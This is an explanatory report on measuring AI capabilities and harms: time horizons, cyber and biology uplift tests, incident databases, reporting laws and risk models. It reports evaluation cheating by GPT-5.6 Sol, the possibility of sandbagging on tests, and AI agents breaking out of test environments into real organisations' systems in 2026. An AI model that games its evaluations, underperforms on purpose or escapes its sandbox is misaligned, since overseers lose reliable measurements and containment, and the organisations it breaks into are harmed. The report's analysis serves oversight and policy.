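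METR first pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

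where P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. On the same curve, its chance of success would be 23% on an eight-hour task and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

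The right point on the curve depends on the use. A hospital that wants AI to run its equipment needs success far more often than 80% of the time, while a criminal who can easily try again might be content with 10%. But retrying helps less than one might expect, because a model may fail the same task every time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

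The time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long an AI can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster than humans when they succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, but that was machine time, so it cannot be compared with a horizon of 15.4 hours. METR's human times also come from professionals who are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often finish much sooner.

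### How firm the trend is

In the original study, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) added more tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days since 2024. In March, it corrected a mistake in its calculations.

The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these results depend on the human times. METR treats the times as exact, even for tasks that few or no people completed. Allowing for uncertainty in the times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for people who tried and failed raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger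 professionals, the doubling time could also be wrong, but outsiders lack the data to check.

Doubling an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

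The trend is therefore better evidence for policy than any single horizon. An official can fairly say that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling within months. A law that applied to models with a horizon above ten hours would be much harder to defend, because a different method could put the same model at six or 15 hours.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from one set of attempts. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

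| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each of the three treatments has an argument for it, but METR did not regard any of them as a robust measurement. A model that cheats has not done the task, but counting cheating as failure can understate its ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although an official worried about hacking might consider finding hidden information a relevant skill. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

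Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

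Since May, METR has described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long.

In November METR published results from a revised set of tests. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of these, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been "clearly below"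 it. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and at most they suggest that models are improving at this work but are not yet dependable.

### Tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, and results can be very different on other kinds of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for tasks that involve seeing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

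*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models complete tasks of different lengths for their own staff. Google's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes. Naam puts OpenAI's figure at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from a general index of AI ability are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

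These gaps come partly from how people measure time. As Naam acknowledges, an expert in a field might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. If that were true of most tasks, the gaps would shrink to about fourfold and threefold. They would still matter, but METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. METR explains on its tracker that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's job.

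The company data are better evidence of how much AI speeds up research, while METR's tasks allow fairer comparisons between models. Neither measures how much AI would help an attacker, who may care less than an employer about tidy work.

### AISI's cyber tests

AISI's Trends Report brings together two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed 50%. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which usually requires more than ten years of experience.

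AISI also applied METR's method to these tasks. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. D'Cruz and colleagues call eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. Experts estimated how long each task would take a person, rather than measuring it, so the lengths are less certain than the upward trend.

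Single tasks don't test whether a model can string many steps together, so AISI uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must move from one machine to the next. The report gives results for the first three of nine stages in one range, each tested separately. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

These results soon looked dated, because Claude Mythos Preview and the two models that solved Zero Energy completed whole attacks on simulated networks in 2026. These were different networks, so the results can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but they show that models no longer generally fail at long attacks.

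AISI's tests on unwatched networks do not show how often such attacks would succeed against active defenders. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and the model never fails at any of them. If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, it will succeed 55% of the time. If they have a 10% chance, it will succeed only 4% of the time. These detection rates are invented, but they show why a perfect score on an unwatched network is compatible with very different levels of risk. AISI could narrow the range by repeating its tests against a security team and recording when the team first noticed the intruder. The break-in at Hugging Face proves that real defences can fail, but a single incident is not enough to estimate how often they do.

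### Trials of uplift

Researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly giving some people access to AI, letting the others use only the internet, and comparing the results. Because access is assigned at random, a large difference is unlikely to come from one group's greater skill.

Results from written biology tests look alarming. By 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts with PhDs on AISI's questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. AISI also asked people without expertise to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if a hypothetical 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group.

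Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In February 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and used models available at the time. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

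The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Because so few participants completed the sequence, the 95% interval for the effect on completion runs from a cut of nearly 80% to almost a threefold increase. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed it about seven times in ten. Detecting a doubling reliably would take more than 600 participants.

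The individual tasks were more informative, since more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

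The trial cannot rule out a large effect from later models, and developers had already released stronger ones by the time the results appeared. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might need advice on only one difficult step, or about a group with many months to practise. AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But persistent people may both use the model more and do better anyway, so this correlation doesn't prove that the model helped.

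A government that wants current evidence will have to fund such trials regularly and plan them before the next models are released. Measuring how far each participant gets would also be useful, because a trial that records only complete success can miss AI's help with earlier steps.

### Signs of a misleading score

A test is saturated when the models are so good, or so bad, that it cannot separate them. In one easy AISI task, models fetched genetic sequences from an online database. Once models succeeded every time, better ones could not score higher. Readers can suspect saturation when several leading models have nearly the same score close to the maximum, which may be below 100% because the marking scheme has wrong answers to some questions. Active Site's main result had the opposite problem. So few people in either group succeeded that a difference between the groups was hard to detect.

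Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. The clearest sign is a sharp fall in the score on new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark for school mathematics. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both sets. AISI developed its biology and chemistry questions privately, which should make contamination less likely. If a developer reports a high score on a public test that is several years old, results on a newer or private test are a useful check.

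Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model. After two weeks of improving the tools and instructions around one model, AISI raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by almost ten percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as much text processing as the original to reach a 25% success rate. A determined attacker might make similar improvements, so a quick test can understate the danger. A report should state which tools the model had, how much computing it could use, and whether its score was still rising at that limit. If two teams give the same model very different scores, elicitation is one of the first things to check.

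Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a dangerous task. Models can sandbag when instructed to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models reasoning about doing badly on purpose and found none, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search could not rule out sandbagging that left no trace in the models' written reasoning, and AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

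Outsiders can rarely spot this problem from a score alone. They can check whether a model does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones requiring the same skills, or whether its behaviour changes when testers make the setting more realistic. If a safety report does not say whether anyone looked for such differences, readers have little reason to trust a reassuring result.

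## Counting incidents, harms and safeguards

Capability tests cover only the first steps between what an AI system can do and the damage it might cause. To assess the later steps, including whether defences work and how much victims lose, officials need records of real events. Incident counts depend heavily on who was looking and what they decided to count, even though they look more solid than surveys or forecasts.

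### How an event becomes a data point

For a harm to appear correctly in a database, people have to notice it, connect it to AI and report it, and an editor or a program has to classify it.

Some kinds of harm are much more likely than others to get through all five steps. People notice a crashed robotaxi at once, but a job applicant may never learn that a faulty screening program rejected her. A bank can see a fraudulent transfer without knowing that the caller used a cloned voice. A company that discovers a problem may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Classification can also add events that don't belong, for example if a program mistakes a warning about AI for a harm.

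Harms go unrecorded at several stages, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI causes 10,000 harms in a year. People notice half of them, connect 40% of those to AI, and report a quarter of the harms they connect. Editors then classify 80% of the reports correctly. The database gains 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 400 records, or 4% of the harms. If the police then learn to recognise cloned voices, and the share connected to AI rises from 40% to 60%, the count rises to 600 even though the number of harms is the same.

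### Two databases

The best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, and a largely automatic monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's rules, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor.

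| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | News, court filings, official notices and other public documents | News articles from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 a day |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm, or a near miss, in a specific event where AI played an important role | Actual harm ("incidents") and events that could plausibly lead to harm ("hazards") |
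| Duplicates | Editors add later articles to the existing record | A program groups similar events, but may treat articles that appear after four days as new events |
| Size | Record numbers reached 1,618 in July 2026 | About 19,500 entries in early December 2026 |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew by about 24 entries a day between mid-September and the start of December, while the AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day from May to July. Much of this gap comes from how the OECD defines a hazard, which is broad enough that a speech about the dangers of AI can raise the total. On 1 December, its list included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

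The OECD's program also sometimes merges separate events or lists the same event twice. On the same day, one entry covered a breach of Canadian government networks, and a second combined what appears to be the same breach with AISI's test on the simulated Zero Energy network. The program labelled the combined entry as actual harm, although the British test took place in a laboratory. In September, the OECD list had two entries for a single call by technology executives to slow AI development.

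The AI Incident Database has fewer such mistakes, but its count depends on what its editors have time to research. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 records added from May to July. The database had added 108 from November to January, by Atherton's count, and 109 from February to April, so the latest figure is more than a third higher. But only about a third of the first 122 incidents on the list happened between May and July, and one dates from 2020. At least 15 of the new records concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local news. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harms occur.

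Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that incidents from past years are still being added to the database, so old totals can also change. Officials comparing this year with an earlier one should therefore check how long editors have had to add incidents to each.

Neither count measures marginal risk. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. This test excludes events whose reports merely mention AI, but it includes a scam with a cloned voice even if the same criminals would otherwise have defrauded the same victim by email. The database also omits accidents that AI prevented.

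### Coding severity

A simple total gives every entry the same weight. The OECD's list for 1 December has one entry for fake photographs showing two South Korean actors on a date, and one for the Canadian breach, which compromised 125,000 documents. A severity code would let analysts count serious harms separately, but coders would have to agree on how to compare a damaged reputation with a leaked file.

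The OECD uses a language model to assign each event's severity and other details from up to three articles. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar project, which uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's records under five schemes. In a pilot study, its researchers compared eight models with two expert reviewers who read the reports independently. This is a sensible check, because a model that started rating events as "severe" slightly more often could create a trend even if the incidents themselves had not changed. Analysts should recode a sample of old incidents whenever they change the model.

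A common reporting format would let agencies match their records reliably, which they can't do if one records the date of a harm and another the date of the article about it. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes work on shared definitions and a common reporting framework, so that governments can learn from incidents in other countries. The OECD is also developing a form for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would add cases that journalists missed, but would also raise the count.

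### Denominators

Even a complete count would not show whether a technology was becoming safer, because people may be using it more. For example, if reported incidents with AI assistants doubled from 100 to 200 in a year while use tripled from one million sessions to three million, the rate would fall by a third, from 100 incidents per million sessions to about 67.

The count could also double because reporting doubled, with no change in use or safety. Suppose the assistants cause 1,000 harms each year. If 10% reach the database in the first year and 20% in the second because more journalists are looking for them, the count again rises from 100 to 200.

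These effects combine in a simple formula. If U is the number of uses, h the harms per use and d the share of harms that reach the database, the expected count is

C = U × h × d.

Harm per use (h) can't be calculated from an incident count alone, because the count also depends on the amount of use (U) and the share of harms reported (d). If the count doubles while use triples and the share reported doubles, harm per use has fallen by two-thirds. Companies could publish U, but estimating d usually requires an independent audit.

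The right measure of harm depends on the decision. A hospital choosing an AI tool wants to know the harm per patient. A government deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs the total number of victims, which can rise even as the rate falls if use grows fast enough.

The OECD compares the number of AI incidents with the number of AI events in the news. It notes that incidents have fallen as a share of these events even as they seem to attract more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Shares help correct for the growing number of articles about AI, but they still depend on what the news covers. A month of heavy reporting on stock prices, for example, would lower the incident share even if AI had become no safer.

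When two lists cover the same kind of harm, analysts can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. If one list has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear on both, then the second list includes 30% of the incidents on the first. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000, of which 560 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. The assumption fails if both lists draw on the same newspapers, as the two AI databases partly do. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

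### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations while developers were training or testing the agents. More cases emerged in September.

| Break-in | When it happened | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
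| An OpenAI agent into an Australian Medicare data portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August; the public heard in September |

A chart of the break-ins by date of disclosure would show none from April to June and then a sudden cluster in July, while a chart by date of event would start in April and look much less abrupt. Several reports in the same month can mean that break-ins have become more common or that older ones have come to light together, and at least some of those reported in July were older.

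The disclosures also came from sources that knew different things. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, reported as a victim that could see the damage but not everything the attackers had done beforehand. Anthropic reported on its own models. Anadolu Agency described the cause as misconfigured evaluations, meaning the tests had not been sealed off as intended. Outsiders could not learn that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack until late August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation.

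The attack could count as one incident because it had one main victim, or as 700 because that many agents took part. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a whole campaign and also its separate events when it is useful to be able to find those individually. Anyone counting the records should therefore check for overlap.

The OECD's program handled the same events badly. One entry in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) combines the Hugging Face attack with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The break-ins by both companies' models appear again in an entry dated 14 September and placed in Israel. An entry for the Medicare breach is dated 10 November because the Australian government announced its response that day. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's total for May to July omits several cases from late July, including some of the quarter's most important, because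 its editors processed them too late for the quarterly roundup.

The break-ins show that the problem affects more than one developer, and they provide a minimum count of cases. They cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran with a route to the internet or how many of those agents' records the companies have searched. AISI's tests are more useful for estimating a rate, because AISI knows how many times it ran each model, but the tests took place on simulated networks.

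A developer could estimate how often break-ins occur by reviewing a random sample of its records. Suppose it ran 50,000 agent sessions, reviewed a random 5,000 and found three break-ins. Its best estimate would be 30 break-ins across all the sessions, with a 95% interval from about six to 88. If it had reviewed only sessions that already seemed suspicious, three would be a minimum, and the number in the other 45,000 sessions would be unknown.

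### What companies must report

Australia's case shows why a duty to report matters. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government did not hear about the June breach until September. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027.

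A California law known as SB 53 has required incident reporting since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1m per violation.

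CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that California's law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has become real. Such a risk means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1bn of theft or damage. On that reading, the state's count for summer 2026 could have been zero. The National Law Review's summary of the law also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls, so a break-out that involved deception might count.

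In September Governor Newsom asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to act on them.

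New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the laws in California and Illinois, which also include incident reporting.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the European rules seem more likely than California's to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

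Because of these differences, officials cannot compare the number of reports in California with the number in Europe. A change in the law also makes it hard to compare reports from the same place over time. If California lowers its threshold in 2027 and receives 40 reports after a year with none, the increase will not show whether AI has become less safe. The state could preserve the comparison by publishing how many of the 40 would have met the old threshold.

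### Near misses

Serious accidents are usually too rare to reveal a trend, so other industries also collect reports of near misses, events that almost caused harm. The aviation industry learned the value of these reports after a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

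The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats whether reports go to a regulator or an independent agency as an important design choice. It also considers how mandatory reporting of serious events can work alongside voluntary reporting of the rest.

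An AI agent that tries to leave its test network and fails would be a useful near miss to count. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude such cases from their database because they do not count an event as a near miss if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. That is reasonable for an archive of public harms, but a regulator would want to know about blocked attempts. A fall from 200 blocked attempts to 100 would be hard to explain by chance, whereas a fall from two break-ins to one could easily be luck. The regulator would still need to know how many sessions the company ran and whether it had changed its monitoring.

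Voluntary reports can miss most harms. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' incident reports with a review of patients' records, and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the harms. A hospital may therefore have many reports because its staff are careful rather than because its wards are dangerous. If governments punish AI developers for every reported near miss, the most honest companies will look the worst and the others will learn to report less. Regular checks of a random sample of records, as in the hospital study, would show which companies were under-reporting.

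### Rating companies' safeguards

Governments can also track what companies do to prevent harm. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the campaigning organisation that supported the AI Risk Barometer. FLI collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Independent reviewers then grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each company's overall grade combines its grades in the six areas.

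In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+. Both later disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A better grade does not mean a lower risk. The index measures disclosed effort, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had. Risk also depends on how capable the models are, how many people use them and whether the safeguards work. The incidents do not prove that the grades were wrong, since these two companies build some of the most capable models, and a less open company might have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

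The overall grade also depends on how the areas are weighted. In an invented example with two areas, company A scores 4.0 for openness and 1.0 for preventing current harms, while company B scores 2.0 and 2.8. With equal weights, A leads by 2.5 to 2.4. If preventing current harms counts for 60%, B leads by 2.48 to 2.2. Neither set of weights is objectively correct, and FLI has its own view of which dangers matter most. An official would do better to use the grades for the separate areas, and to recalculate the ranking with other weights before relying on it.

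The separate grades can help a regulator decide what to ask a company. The regulator could request test results from a company with a low grade for risk assessment, and ask one with a low grade for governance who has the authority to stop a release. To find out whether the safeguards work, the regulator would need measurements such as what share of agents' attempts to leave a test network the company blocked, and how long it took to notice the attempts that succeeded.

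## Turning indicators into a risk estimate

An official can have an AI model's test scores, a count of past attacks and a panel's opinions and still not know how much damage to expect. Risk models combine this evidence into an estimate by describing how a harm would come about and putting a number on each part of that process.

Suppose criminals try 100 times a year to trick companies into paying false invoices. If they succeed in 5% of attempts and steal $2m with each success, the expected loss is 100 × 0.05 × $2m = $10m a year. If using AI to write emails and clone voices lets them make 150 attempts a year and succeed in 8% of them, the expected loss rises to $24m, so the marginal risk from AI is $14m a year.

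The extra attempts alone would have added $5m, and the higher success rate alone $6m. The other $3m comes from the higher success rate also applying to the 50 extra attempts. An analyst who studied the two effects separately and added them up would miss that $3m.

The 8% success rate with AI is the hardest of these numbers to justify. If it could be anywhere from 6% to 12%, the total loss is between $18m and $36m, and the marginal risk is between $8m and $26m.

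### Building a scenario

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed version of this method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate what each part would be without AI, and pick indicators of what AI can do. They then ask experts how the capabilities measured by each indicator would change those estimates, and combine the answers.

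A scenario needs an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks, far too many to model. SaferAI kept nine that were realistic and likely to become easier with AI, most of which had been common in the past. They range from an amateur altering invoices to a leading state stealing aircraft designs.

Each of the nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. SaferAI split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

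### Estimating the baseline

One model covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their computers and demand a ransom. Nobody has a list of such gangs, so SaferAI estimated their number. It started with about 700 groups that use ransomware supplied by larger criminal organisations, and assumed that 200 of them were the right size. It estimated that 40% of those 200 groups attack small and medium-sized companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software weakness. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40.

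The second 40% came from a single article. Other industry sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Their measures differed slightly, but using 90% would have more than doubled the number of gangs, and therefore the estimated damage.

The researchers put the chance of getting into a company's network at 60%, of running malicious code there at 50%, and of gaining administrator access at 70%. Each figure assumes that the gang has succeeded in the previous step, so analysts can multiply them to get the chance of completing every step. Each of the eight steps from getting in to copying out the data has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance of completing all eight is only about 8%.

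### From a test score to a probability

The next task is to estimate how much AI would change these numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for a single step, the creation and deployment of malware. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

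A group of security experts was told that a criminal gang had a 25% chance of completing the step without AI. The experts then looked at five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the gang's chance of completing the step if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Their estimates implied a chance of 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark.

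The upper range is so wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought many gangs have weak technical skills and would gain a lot from AI that could solve the hard puzzles. The other thought real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, so the AI would help only a little. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, and the researchers recommend trials that compare people with and without AI.

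The study demonstrates a method, but its results are too weak to support a policy. Only seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the task. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, and one lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after a short discussion. Some felt inclined to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

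For the full ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part in an elicitation under the IDEA protocol. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten parts of the model at five levels of AI ability. One specialist gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

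Repeating the process for the other eight risk models would have taken too much of the specialists' time, so SaferAI instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts. For the ransomware model, SaferAI could compare these answers with those of human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, even though SaferAI had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could. The estimates in the other eight models may therefore be much too low.

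### Carrying the uncertainty through

Every estimate in such a model has a range, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each part at random from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how likely each size of loss is, given the experts' beliefs. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would give a misleadingly wide range, because the extremes rarely coincide.

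In each run, SaferAI's program takes all the values from the same expert. An expert who expects more gangs may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing different experts' answers within a run would lose that connection.

In the fraud example, suppose the number of attempts and the loss per fraud are also uncertain. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Marginal risk |
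|---|---|---|
| Attempts with AI | 120 to 200 | $9.2m to $22m |
| Success rate with AI | 6% to 12% | $8m to $26m |
| Loss per fraud, with or without AI | $1m to $4m | $7m to $28m |

The loss per fraud affects this estimate most, although it has nothing to do with AI. Data from insurance claims might therefore improve the estimate more than another capability test would. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs affect an estimate most, which can save a government from paying for precise measurements of inputs that hardly change the result.

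Suppose that each input has a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of each extreme, and that the inputs are independent. The average marginal risk is then $18.4m, not $14m, because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. The marginal risk has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding $20m. The total loss could reach $96m, but only if all three inputs take their highest values, which has a one-in-64 chance.

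The independence assumption is doubtful, because more criminals would probably try fraud if it became easier. If attempts and success rates always rose and fell together, the chance of a $96m loss would be one in 16. Murray and colleagues leave this connection out of their models, though they acknowledge that a higher chance of success could attract more attackers.

### What the nine models showed

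SaferAI compared the expected damage without useful AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine risk models, the 2025 AI increased the expected damage. The largest increase was in the model of amateurs who alter invoices, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The hypothetical AI increased the risk further.

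None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every model. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. A government that looks only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the added risk.

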